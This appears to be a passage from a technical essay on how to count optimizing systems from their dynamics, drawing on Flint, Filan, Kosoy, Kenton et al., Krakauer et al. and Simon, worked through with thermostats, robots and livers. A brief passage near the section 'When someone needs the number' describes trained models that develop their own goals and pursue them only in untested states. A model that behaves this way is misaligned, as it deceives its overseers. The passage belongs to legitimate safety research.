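and let one switch set a and another set b, each to one of 25 values from −3 to 3 in steps of 0.25. The needles return to the centre exactly when ab < 1, which is true of 415 of the 625 settings. If the switches choose a new setting at random whenever the needles run away, they need about 1.5 settings on average to find one that works.

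The slow part also lets the machine recover from changes to its own wiring. Suppose it has settled with a = 2 and b = −1, and someone reverses the wire that carries y's effect on x. This makes a effectively −2, so the product ab is 2 and the needles run away.

The switches start stepping again and stop at one of the 415 settings that work under the reversed wiring. Reversing a wire changes the needles' law of motion, as carving Flint's ball into a cube changes the ball's, but for the needles and switches together it is a disturbance from which the machine recovers.

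The arrangement of the slow parts matters a lot when there are many fast ones. Suppose ten such pairs of needles do not affect one another. If a single relay resets all the switches whenever any pair runs away, all ten pairs must reach a working setting at the same time, which takes about 60 attempts on average. If each pair has its own relay, it keeps a working setting while the others are still being reset, and all ten have working settings after about three rounds.

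## Whether attractors can tell one optimizing system from two

A description of a homeostat as ten separate pairs of needles already gives the number of parts. Someone who knows only how a whole system moves has to work that number out. A short argument suggests that attractors and basins alone are not enough to do this, even if attractors define optimization. A single optimizing system can have the same attractors and basins as a pair of them. Any count that uses only attractors and basins gives the same number for both, so it is wrong for at least one.

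The first premise is hard to dispute, so the argument depends on whether such cases exist. Even if they do, one could try to count optimizing systems from the full motion, which contains more information than the attractors, or look for a test that works only in some cases.

### Parts that leave no trace

Suppose a heated room's temperature differs from its setting by y, and y′ = −y. The room has one target, y = 0, which attracts every state, so its only attractors are ∅ and {0}. By Flint's definition, it is a nearly ideal optimizing system. But joining it to an independent continuous-time system adds nothing to that system's attractor lattice.

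This is an inference from the product theorem and not part of the theorem itself. By the theorem, every joint attractor is a finite union of pairs A × B, and here B can only be ∅ or {0}. A pair that includes ∅ is empty, and the other pairs combine into

(A₁ × {0}) ∪ (A₂ × {0}) = (A₁ ∪ A₂) × {0}.

Since A₁ ∪ A₂ is an attractor of the first system, each joint attractor corresponds to exactly one attractor of that system, and the order stays the same. So x′ = x − x³ has five attractors alone, and the joint system still has five when we add one heated room or a thousand.

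A system consisting only of a thousand such rooms has two attractors, just as one room does. A steadily turning clock hand also has two, the empty set and the full circle. We therefore cannot tell from the lattice whether someone has added an optimizing system, a clock hand or nothing. If we leave out the states in which the tree is dead, the tree in Peru and the thermostat in Oslo together have the same two-element lattice as either one alone.

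The state space shows the number of variables, which the lattice discards, but that number doesn't determine how many optimizing systems there are. The target of one heated room is a point on a line, and the target of two is a point in a square. A ball sinking through thick syrup to the bottom of a round bowl also has two position coordinates, and in suitable units it obeys x′ = −x, y′ = −y, exactly as the two rooms do. Most people would count one optimizing system in the bowl and two in the rooms, although the attractors, basins and motion are the same.

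### One motion with many divisions

Even if we assume that the system x′ = −x, y′ = −y has two parts, we cannot tell from the motion which two they are. Any combination u = px + qy obeys u′ = −u, so any two different directions in the plane give a pair of independent parts. For the heated rooms, the parts could be the average of the two deviations and the difference between them. If the rooms are 3 degrees and 1 degree too warm, the average is 2 and the difference is 2, and both shrink at the same rate as the deviations themselves. The motion fits a pair of thermostats that each control one room and, equally well, a pair of devices in which one corrects the average and the other evens out the difference.

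This example is special because both rates are equal. If y moves twice as fast, so that x′ = −x and y′ = −2y, then x and y are the only straight-line directions that separate the motion. But curved coordinates also work. Let w = y + cx² for any number c. Then

w′ = −2y + 2cx·(−x) = −2(y + cx²) = −2w,

so x and w are independent parts as well, and there is a different division for every c.

The choice of division also affects what counts as disturbing one part. Suppose someone moves x from 0 to 1 and leaves y alone. This disturbs only one part in the division into x and y, but it disturbs both in the division with c = 1, because w rises by 1 too. To disturb only the first part in that second division, we would have to lower y by 1 at the same time. We therefore can't tell one system from two just by pushing one part and watching the other, because we first have to decide which pushes affect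 only one part.

For many systems this freedom disappears. In *Existence and Uniqueness of Global Koopman Eigenfunctions for Stable Fixed Points*, Kvalheim and Revzen (2019) prove that infinitely smooth coordinates that make the motion toward a resting point exactly linear throughout its basin are unique, apart from linear changes, if no rate of approach equals a sum of two or more of the rates, with repeats allowed. Rates of 1 and 2 fail this condition because 2 = 1 + 1, which is why the motion stays linear when the term cx² is added. Equal rates satisfy the condition, but the remaining linear changes then allow any choice of axes.

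With rates of 1 and 1.5, the condition holds and the rates differ, so any smooth division into two independent one-variable parts gives x and y again, possibly rescaled. The full motion therefore sometimes determines the parts, but only if we require smooth coordinates. Without that requirement, y + c|x|^1.5 could replace y for any nonzero c, because it also shrinks at rate 1.5. It has a continuous slope but infinite curvature at x = 0, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

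One could dismiss the ambiguous cases as coincidences, since two measured rates are never exactly equal. But identical parts are common, and nearly equal rates cause almost the same difficulty. If two rooms have rates of 1 and 1.01, their average a and difference d obey

a′ = −1.005a + 0.0025d,  d′ = −1.005d + 0.01a.

These are no longer independent, but an observer would have to measure rates to within about one percent to find out.

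Smoothness also matters for motion that spirals. The system

x′ = −x + y,  y′ = −x − y

brings every state to (0, 0), as the two rooms do, but it circles the centre on the way. No smooth change of coordinates divides it into two independent one-variable parts, because such parts would approach the centre without circling. A continuous change does. If each point at distance r from the centre turns through an additional angle of −ln r, the spirals become straight lines and the motion becomes u′ = −u, v′ = −v. The turning gets faster and faster toward the centre, so the change is not smooth there. Since continuous changes of coordinates preserve attractors and basins, nothing that depends only on attractors and basins can distinguish the spiral from the two rooms.

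Away from resting points, the motion contains even less evidence about its parts. In a small enough region, suitable coordinates make any smooth motion look like steady movement in a straight line, however strongly its variables interact. *A Minimal Set of Koopman Eigenfunctions* (2023) describes a way of splitting motion into coordinates that are independent, cross at right angles and each increase at rate 1, and notes that the splitting is not unique. Dropping the right-angle requirement allows even more splittings. For example, if p and q both increase at rate 1, so do p and q + ½ sin(p − q). Evidence that two parts interact must therefore come from a larger region or from resting points.

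### What attractors can rule out

The recurrent components are useful here because they include the places where the motion comes to rest. For two independent flows (systems in continuous time), the recurrent components of the combined system are all the pairs made of one component from each flow, as Kalies and Wehbe showed in proving the product theorem. The number of components in the combined system is therefore the product of the numbers for the two flows. Motion can pass from one pair to another only if each flow can move from its component in the first pair to its component in the second, or stay where it is if the two are the same.

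A system with exactly three recurrent components cannot be two independent flows that each have more than one, because the numbers of components multiply and 3 is prime. One example is x′ = x − x³, whose components are the resting points −1, 0 and 1. A system with only one variable would not be expected to divide, but the same reasoning applies to a network of a thousand variables with two stable states, one unstable state between them and no other recurrent motion.

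The order of the components can rule out a division when their number doesn't. Four pairs of equations on the unit square show this, and each has four components:

- **Independent growth:** x′ = x(1 − x), y′ = y(1 − y).
- **Mutual help:** x′ = x(1 − x)(1 + y/2), y′ = y(1 − y)(1 + x/2).
- **Mild competition:** x′ = x(1 − x − y/2), y′ = y(1 − y − x/2).
- **Strong competition:** x′ = x(1 − x − 2y), y′ = y(1 − y − 2x).

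| Pair | Components, in the order in which motion can pass between them | Could the pair be two independent flows with two components each? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent growth | (0, 0), then (1, 0) and (0, 1), then (1, 1) | yes, and it is |
| Mutual help | the same | the order allows it, but the parts interact |
| Mild competition | (0, 0), then (1, 0) and (0, 1), then (⅔, ⅔) | the order allows it, but the parts interact |
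| Strong competition | (0, 0), then (⅓, ⅓), then (1, 0) and (0, 1) | no |

If a system consists of two parts, each of which has two components and can pass from one to the other, the whole system must have one component at the start, two in the middle and one at the end. Strong competition has two at the end, so no change of coordinates can turn it into such a pair. Counting attractors would not reveal this difference, because strong competition and independent growth both have six.

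Mutual help shows that a pair can pass the test even when its parts interact. The added factors are always positive, so they change how fast each variable grows but not whether it grows. The pair therefore has the same six attractors and basins as independent growth. But near y = 0, y grows at rate 1 if x is at 0 and at rate 1.5 if x is at 1. In an independent pair, this rate could not depend on x. Smooth changes of coordinates preserve the rates at a resting point, so they cannot remove the dependence.

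A more serious limitation is that the test cannot rule out divisions in which one part has a single component, since multiplying by 1 doesn't change the number of components. A heated room with one target that attracts everything has a single component, so the test can never refute the claim that such a room is one of the parts. The optimizing systems it misses are therefore the ones that best fit Flint's definition.

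The counting test also works only in continuous time. The map x → −tanh(2x) has two recurrent components, the unstable point 0 and a two-step loop. Two independent copies have five components instead of four, because the two loops together form two components, one in which they run in step and one in which they run out of step. Since 5 is prime, someone who applied the test would wrongly conclude that the copies could not be independent.

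Even a correct proof of independence might not give the number people have in mind. Suppose a ball sinks through syrup onto a surface of height

(x² − 1)²/4 + (y² − 1)²/4,

which has four hollows. Its position obeys x′ = x − x³ and y′ = y − y³, so its eastward and northward positions are two independent flows with three components each. Two beads on separate wires can obey the same equations. By Flint's definition each coordinate is an optimizing system in both cases, but few people would say that the ball is two optimizers.

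### Flint and Filan on the liver

Flint responds to such difficulties by proposing to "dissolve the concept of an optimizer" and ask only about the whole system. Daniel Filan had used the human liver as a counterexample to definitions that call something an optimizer when an outcome would be much less likely without it. A person whose liver fails cannot earn money, so these definitions seem to make the liver an optimizer of its owner's income. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint replies that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system and that the liver is necessary for it, but that the question of whether the liver does the optimizing does not in general have an answer.

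Filan answered that a liver is clearly an optimizer, because it performs its tasks fairly reliably and keeps conditions in the body stable, but that it doesn't optimize income. Filan had asked what the liver optimizes, whereas Flint took the question to be whether it is an optimizer at all.

A small model shows that Filan's distinction makes sense. Let ℓ be how well the liver works, with 1 as its healthy level, and let m be how far the owner's savings fall short of a fixed goal:

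ℓ′ = 1 − ℓ,  m′ = −ℓm.

(Flint's own version of the target is a high bank balance, which has no upper limit and so is not an attractor.) If the liver stops working and ℓ stays at 0, the shortfall never shrinks, so the liver is necessary for reaching the goal. But emptying the bank account does not affect ℓ, and if the liver is damaged, ℓ returns to 1 whatever the savings are. On this reading, the liver has a target of its own and does not steer the savings. We can't tell this from the attractors, because the only non-empty one is the state with a healthy liver and no shortfall, but we can tell it from the equations once we have agreed that ℓ and m are the right variables.

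Shah's definition of solving a task, by contrast, has the same problem Filan raised. If a person lacks a working liver but is otherwise ready to work, adding one turns the person and the economy into an optimizing system for income, so the liver counts as solving the task of making money. Shah's tentative amendment would probably exclude the liver, because it does not maintain the income when its owner behaves erratically.

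Flint supports the dissolution with two comparisons. The first is a planet and a star, where Flint thinks it makes no sense to ask which is orbiting. That is right if one records only their positions relative to each other, because this motion depends on their combined mass and not on which is heavier. Measured against distant stars, however, the Earth moves about 330,000 times as far as it makes the Sun move. The second is a car's fuel pump, which is necessary for the car to move but isn't uniquely responsible. This example is less helpful to Flint, since most people would say the pump isn't the engine because the car has an engine somewhere else.

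The growing tree fits Flint's view better. Natural selection produced the seed, but it is outside the sealed region in which the tree grows. The tree's DNA is a more plausible engine, but Flint argues that it can do nothing without the cells' machinery and the rest of the tree, and that changing it in a few cells would hardly affect the tree's growth. The second reason is weak on its own because, as a reader of the essay pointed out, a well-built AI might also survive the loss of a server or some data corruption and still be the system's engine. Flint agreed that duality is therefore a poor measure of whether a system contains something like an AI.

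Flint's conclusion is also more cautious than the talk of dissolving suggests. Flint claims only that we should not expect "is X an optimizer?" to always have an answer, and accepts that a robot carrying a vase divides fairly clearly into engine and object, and that the concept of an optimizer remains useful in design. Dovetail's wiki page *Optimizer* also notes that most definitions of optimization do not identify a separate thing that does the optimizing. The two rooms and the ball in the bowl support Flint's weaker claim, because their attractors and even their motion do not determine how many optimizers there are.

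### What Kosoy thinks is missing

Vanessa Kosoy objects in a review to starting from optimizing systems at all, arguing that Flint's definition leaves out learning, an essential property of agents. An agent can steer any universe in a class toward an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. A definition without this property groups very different dangers together. Bacteria optimize for infection and a warming climate optimizes for higher temperatures, but neither calls for the same precautions as an AI.

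Part of this property can be expressed with attractors. Suppose a controller acts on x, but its effect may be normal or reversed:

x′ = su, where s is either 1 or −1.

The fixed rule u = −x brings x to 0 if s = 1 and drives it away from 0 if s = −1, where s is the direction in which the action u moves x. If we include s in the state as a coordinate that never changes, the basin of this rule's target covers only half of the possible universes. A controller that first tests which way its action moves x can bring x to 0 in both, so its basin is wider. The homeostat does something similar when it recovers from a reversed wire.

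A system can have a wide basin of attraction without learning. For example, a ball rolls to the bottom of valleys of many different shapes without learning anything about them. Kosoy therefore seems right that the definition leaves something out, especially for anyone who wants to distinguish AI from pandemics.

Learning would less clearly help with counting optimizing systems. We can ask whether something can steer many universes only if we can move it from one universe to another, and to do that we must already have separated it from its surroundings. Kosoy recognizes this problem, and describes the main difficulty of embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they act on, as defining learning without an unphysical split between agent and world. Until someone has made that split, we can use the criterion to judge whether a given part is an agent, but not to count how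 many such parts there are.

### When someone needs the number

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether a system is counted as one optimizer or two. Someone who wants to know whether a forest will grow back after a storm needs to know the forest's target and basin, but not how many optimizers it contains.

Filan instead worries that people may write code containing an optimizer without realizing it, and wants to be able to find one by inspecting the code before running it. In a 2021 episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan and Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discuss how this could happen in machine learning. Training selects a model that scores well on some metric, but the model may itself perform optimization, and its goals may differ from those that guided its selection. Checking for this requires a way to tell that there is a second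 optimizer, or at least a second goal.

Flint could answer that we only need to compare targets. If adding the trained model to a system doesn't change the system's target set, it may not matter whether the model is an optimizer. This comparison is reasonable when we can work out the targets. But we can usually find the attractors of a complicated program only by running or simulating it, which Filan hoped to avoid. A model may also move toward the intended target in every state anyone has tried and toward a different target in other states.

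Knowing the targets isn't always enough either. The earlier pair of thermostats without accumulation held their room at 22 degrees with their dials at 18 and 24. If the occupants complain about the electricity bill, Flint's approach can identify the room as an optimizing system with a target of 22 degrees, but it can't show that two devices are working against each other. Turning the dials wouldn't reveal them, because a single thermostat with the same combined strength and two dials, built to aim for the dials' weighted average, would produce exactly the same temperatures at every setting and after every disturbance. But when the room is at 22, the two devices keep heating and cooling, while the single one switches off. To find out which arrangement they have, the occupants would need to measure the power each device uses as well as the temperature.

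## Further tests for picking out the parts

A power meter can reveal two thermostats working against each other, but only if someone thinks to measure power. More general tests each add some information to the attractors and basins, such as a list of permitted disturbances, a probability distribution or a time scale.

Three cases are enough to compare the tests. In the first, two thermostats control separate rooms. One has strength 1 and is set to 18 °C, and the other has strength 2 and is set to 24 °C. In the second, the same thermostats share one room and hold it at 22 °C. In both cases, the rooms exchange heat only with the thermostats. In the third, a robot carries a vase to coordinates stored in the robot's memory. Most people would count two optimizers in each of the first two cases and one in the third.

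### Breaking a part

Flint's duality scale suggests looking for the fragile part. If a system divides clearly into an engine and an object, it recovers from large disturbances of the object, while small disturbances of the engine can stop the optimization. For the robot and the vase, let

x′ = w(a − x),  w′ = 0,

where x is the vase's position along a corridor, a is the stored target, and w is 1 if the robot works and 0 if it doesn't. The vase reaches a from wherever someone puts it. If someone cuts a wire in the robot, w drops to 0 and stays there, and the vase never arrives. The test correctly picks out the robot.

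The test also identifies both thermostats in the separate rooms, because cutting a wire in one device stops convergence only in that device's room. In the shared room, disabling the first device sends the temperature to 24 degrees, and disabling the second sends it to 18. Both devices are therefore essential to reaching the target of 22 degrees. But if the analyst takes the target to be the whole range from 18 to 24, the room still reaches it with either device disabled, so the test identifies neither.

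The analyst also has to decide which disturbances to allow. A light knock can shatter the vase, which then never arrives either, so the vase counts as part of the engine unless the analyst allows only changes of position. To call a flipped bit in the robot's memory a smaller disturbance than moving the vase a metre, the analyst also needs a common scale for the two.

The test can miss an engine that is not fragile, such as the AI mentioned earlier that survives the loss of a server. If the AI runs on three servers and needs only one, no single failure affects the outcome, and the test finds the engine only if someone disables all three together. With 30 components, one might have to try disabling more than a billion different groups.

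Replying to the reader who raised this example, Flint said that the AI systems of the time were fragile because they relied on computing hardware that the world mostly left undisturbed. Flint hoped for systems whose core returns to a stable configuration after damage. For such a system, w′ = 0 in the equations above would become something like w′ = 1 − w. The robot would recover from damage just as the vase recovers from a change of position, so the difference between engine and object that the test relies on would disappear.

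In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan describes a case in which removing the optimizer makes its goal more likely to be achieved. Filan is trying to win a game of Go, unaware that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind, ready to take over if Filan plays badly or vanishes. Removing Filan would make Filan's side more likely to win, but Filan is obviously not optimizing to lose. The fragility test would also miss the first robot if a second robot were waiting in a cupboard to take over after a breakdown. One reply to Filan was that the player may have a different goal, such as winning alone, which removal would defeat, but then one must know the goal before finding the optimizer.

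### Changing one region

Dovetail's wiki page *Optimizer* proposes a test for systems whose states have locations. If two states differ only in one region, and one leads to optimization while the other doesn't, this is good evidence that the region is responsible, and it makes sense to call the region an optimizer.

In the separate rooms, each thermostat passes the test for its own room, and the robot passes the test for the vase. In the shared room, the result again depends on the target. Switching off either device prevents the room from reaching 22 degrees, but the room still converges unless both are off.

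Power supplies and livers also pass this test. For example, two states that differ only in whether the robot has a charged battery lead to different outcomes for the vase. The test picks out anything necessary for the optimization, which is the problem Filan raised with the liver example.

The test also does not determine where a region ends. Two states that differ only in the robot's fuse also differ only in the robot, and only in the building that contains it, so if the fuse passes, every larger region around it passes too. One could choose the smallest region that passes, but that might be the fuse or a single bit of memory.

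Dovetail gives a different warning, that changing each part separately may lead to optimization even though changing several parts together does not. Suppose a heater has two switches, wired like those for a staircase light, so that it runs only if exactly one is up. If both are down, flipping either one starts the heater but flipping both leaves it off, so neither switch is responsible independently of the other.

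Dovetail also notes that a region may stop being an optimizer if someone moves it or changes its environment. This suggests that we can distinguish thermostats from power supplies by swapping each between systems. If the two separate rooms exchange fuses, they still go to 18 and 24 degrees, but if they exchange thermostats, the first room goes to 24 and the second to 18. Similarly, a liver transplant doesn't give the recipient the donor's savings goal. Swapping locates the part that determines the value of the target, which may be much smaller than what we would call the optimizer. If the thermostats are otherwise identical, exchanging their dial settings is enough to exchange the targets.

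### Turning one dial at a time

Changing one target at a time gives more information than swapping two. Recording how each change affects both outcomes gives a two-by-two table, and each row below contains one. In the second row, the rooms have an opening between them, so each room's temperature changes by 1 degree per hour for every degree of difference. For the robot, the two outcomes are how far east and how far north the vase ends up, in metres.

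| Arrangement | Raising the first target by 3 changes the outcomes by | Raising the second target by 3 changes the outcomes by |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rooms | 3 and 0 | 0 and 3 |
| Rooms with an opening | 1.8 and 0.6 | 1.2 and 2.4 |
| One room | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 |
| Robot and vase | 3 and 0 | 0 and 3 |

For the separate rooms, the table is diagonal, so each dial affects only its own room. With an opening in the wall, each dial still affects its own room more than the other room. In the shared room, both thermometers always show the same change, so the temperatures give no reason to assume two devices.

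The devices' efforts distinguish the two thermostats from the equivalent single one. With the original settings, the two devices heat and cool at a combined 8 degrees per hour even when the room is at rest. Raising the first dial by 3 reduces this to 4, because the settings are now closer together, while raising the second dial instead increases it to 12. The equivalent single thermostat would stay off in each case. One electricity meter for the whole room is enough to detect the difference, even if we don't know where the devices are. However, someone could build a single device that wastes energy in the same pattern.

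The robot's table is also diagonal, although there is only one robot. Its memory holds separate east and north coordinates, and changing one doesn't affect the other. The table therefore shows how many targets can be adjusted independently, not how many devices there are. Breaking the robot would stop the vase from reaching either coordinate, which suggests combining this test with the first one. But a power cut would also stop both thermostats in the separate rooms if they shared a circuit.

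The test requires knowing which changes are changes of target. A reader of Flint's essay pointed out that one can retarget a heating system by tampering with its sensor instead of its dial. In the shared room, lowering the first dial by 3 degrees, making the first sensor read 3 degrees too high, and opening a window that removes 3 degrees per hour all lower the resting temperature from 22 to 21.

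Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, similarly object to using Flint's retargetability to find the agent in a causal model, because intervening on almost any variable changes the outcome. Dovetail's *Optimization* lists retargetability among the measures one can define if a system contains an optimizer, so on that view it measures an optimizer one has already found.

### Changing what actions do

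Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe as well as any plug, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

To turn this into a test, they give each variable in a causal model a second variable, its *mechanism*, which determines how the first depends on the others. Their main example is a mouse on ice that chooses to go left or right. It ends up on the chosen side with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right leads to the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If the experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is on the left with probability 0.9, and the mouse learns this over many trials, it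 starts going left. Under this test, the mouse's choice is a decision because it adapts when its consequences change.

The experimenter can find the mouse's goal by cutting causal links. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adapting to how slippery the ice is, which shows that position was only a means. But the mouse adapts to where the cheese is even though getting it leads to nothing further in the model, so the cheese is the goal. An algorithm then links each decision to the goals it serves and counts each connected group of decisions and goals as one agent.

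This gives a count of the agents, which Flint's definition does not. Kenton and colleagues prove the result correct under five assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to every intervention and that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way.

A thermostat on its own fails the test because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone changed the heater to cool the room. Kenton and colleagues argue that designers who had known about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent. By the same reasoning, a robot with a fixed program is an agent only together with its programmers, unless it can detect and adjust to a change that makes its wheels turn the wrong way.

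This solves part of the problem with livers and power supplies. A battery doesn't change its output when the robot's movements have different effects on the vase, so the battery by itself is not an agent. But someone designed the battery too, and would have chosen another voltage if the robot had needed one. If the test includes creation processes, the thermostat counts as an agent, and the battery probably does too.

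In the shared room, the number of agents the algorithm counts depends on which variables the analyst includes in the model. Suppose the model has only the two designers' choices and the temperature. Both choices adapt to changes in how the devices affect the temperature, so the algorithm links both to the temperature and counts one agent with two decisions. If the analyst adds, for each designer, a variable for how satisfied that designer is with the temperature, each choice adapts to its own designer's satisfaction, and the algorithm counts two agents.

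The opposite happens with the robot. The algorithm counts one agent if a single variable records the vase's distance from its target, because it then links the choices of east and north to the same goal, but it counts two if the errors in each direction have separate variables. Kenton and colleagues assume that only separate agents make decisions independently, because no experiment could show whether one agent or two made such decisions.

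*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises the related objection that the algorithm assumes some variables represent the agents' utilities. It also notes that the mouse counts as an agent in a model with mechanism variables but not in one without them, although the two models describe essentially the same situation. It proposes an alternative that works in ordinary causal models and measures a system's degree of goal-directedness by how well one can predict its behaviour by assuming it has a goal.

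Other recent work starts from a division that the analyst supplies. *Viability Space Decomposition* (2026) treats agents and their environment as open systems that together form a closed one. It allows any division in principle but adopts the one into individual agents and a shared environment. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) measures how disturbances pass in both directions between an agent and its environment. The experimenter sets the boundary between them, as well as the scale of observation and the length of the trial.

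### What the past reveals about the future

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, look for parts without relying on goals or on visible boundaries such as cell membranes. They regard an individual as a collection of variables that carries information from its past into its future. For a candidate system with state S and environment E, they define three quantities:

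A* = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ),  A = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ),  nC = I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ).

Here I is *mutual information*, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and the bar means "if one already knows". A* is how much knowing the system's present state reduces uncertainty about its next state. A is the same reduction for someone who already knows the environment, and nC is how much knowing the environment reduces uncertainty about the system's next state for someone who already knows the system's present state. They associate high A* with organisms and high A with colonies of microbes, which preserve themselves largely through continuing interaction with their surroundings.

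These quantities distinguish the two arrangements of thermostats. Suppose small random disturbances keep affecting the temperatures, independently in the separate rooms. If S is the first device's output and E is the second's, nC is zero for both arrangements. In the separate rooms, the second output carries no information about the first, so each device's information is unique to it and A equals A*. In the shared room, both outputs depend on the same temperature, and with fixed dials one can calculate either output from the other. All their information is therefore common to both, so knowing S as well as E adds nothing and A is zero. The two opposed devices count as one source of information under this measure unless someone varies the dials.

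High individuality is also quite different from strong optimization. Take the heated room from an earlier section, which loses half of any deviation from its resting temperature at each step, and add a small, normally distributed disturbance. If each step leaves a fraction a of the deviation, then

A* = −½ log₂(1 − a²).

With the heater on, a is 0.5 and A* is about 0.2 bits. Without a heater, a is 0.9 and A* is about 1.2 bits. The thermostat returns the room to its target faster, so the room's past is less informative. A thermostat that removed every deviation in one step would reduce A* to zero.

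The measure detects memory. If a dial is equally likely to be at any of 64 settings and nobody touches it, it carries 6 bits from each step to the next. The same is true of the robot's stored coordinates and of a stone that stays wherever someone leaves it. Krakauer and colleagues say that a system completely insensitive to its environment is not really adaptive, so A* alone would not make the stone an organism.

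Finding the boundary is difficult too. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* counts 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide n variables into a system and an environment, which is 1,022 for ten variables. One can't just choose the division with the highest score, because Krakauer and colleagues show that A* and A never fall when the system expands to include more of its environment. If each of two independent rooms scores 0.2 bits, the two together score 0.4. Krakauer and colleagues therefore suggest a penalty for size but don't specify one.

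*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* gives a stricter rule. A group of species counts as an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does, and if adding anything to it makes the prediction worse. Total mutual information cannot serve as the measure of prediction here, because adding variables never lowers it. One option is to divide it by the number of variables, but two identical rooms would then tie, scoring 0.2 bits both separately and together.

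The number of parts can also change over time. *Community First Theory* reports measurements on small groups of dividing *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism. Early on, 97 percent of the cells were strongly coupled to their siblings. When the group had eight cells, 27 percent had become largely self-determined, meaning that their own past was enough to predict their future. Some of the coupling returned before the next division.

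*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) uses an algorithm to find the boundary. A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that separates the inside of an object from the outside, so that once the blanket is known, the inside gives no further information about the outside. In a simulation of a burning fuse, the variables that best tracked the flame belonged to the environment, not to the inside of the object. The algorithm's boundary may therefore differ from the one an observer expects.

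### Fast inside, slow between

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon proposed finding a system's parts by comparing the strength of interactions. A system is *nearly decomposable* if the interactions between its parts are weak, though not negligible, compared with those inside them. Each part then behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them in the long run only through their overall state.

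Simon's example is a building whose rooms contain several cubicles each, with thin partitions between cubicles and thicker walls between rooms. Suppose there are two rooms with two cubicles each. Every cubicle exchanges heat with the other cubicle in its room at a rate of 1 per hour, and with one cubicle on the other side of the wall at a rate of 0.01 per hour. If the first room's cubicles start at different temperatures and the second room's cubicles start at the same temperature, about 0.2 percent of the difference within the first room remains after three hours, compared with 94 percent of the difference between the rooms' averages. Someone who couldn't see the walls could therefore identify the two rooms by recording the cubicles' temperatures and grouping the cubicles that equalize quickly.

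The same method shows how separate thermostats gradually become a single system. Let c be the rate at which heat passes through the opening between their rooms, which was 1 in the table above. With c = 0.01, the rooms settle at 18.06 and 23.97 degrees, almost as if there were no opening. With c = 100, they settle at 21.97 and 22.01, and if a disturbance changes the difference between them, the change almost disappears within a minute. These two rooms behave as one over an hour but are still separate over a few seconds, so the analyst has to choose a time scale before counting systems.

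By Simon's criterion, the robot and the vase form one part while the robot grips the vase, because they move together, but they are separate parts once the robot puts it down. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) likewise treats tightly coupled components as parts of a single agent, and allows independently useful processes to count as several agents. It compares an agent's boundary to the dynamics of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, which can be divided into four subsystems only under certain conditions.

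Simon's criterion picks out parts whether or not they optimize anything, so an unheated cubicle counts as much as a heated one. It also tends to merge systems that work against each other. The two thermostats in the shared room have targets 6 degrees apart, but each responds as strongly to the other's effect on the temperature as to its own, so there is no weak link at which to divide them.
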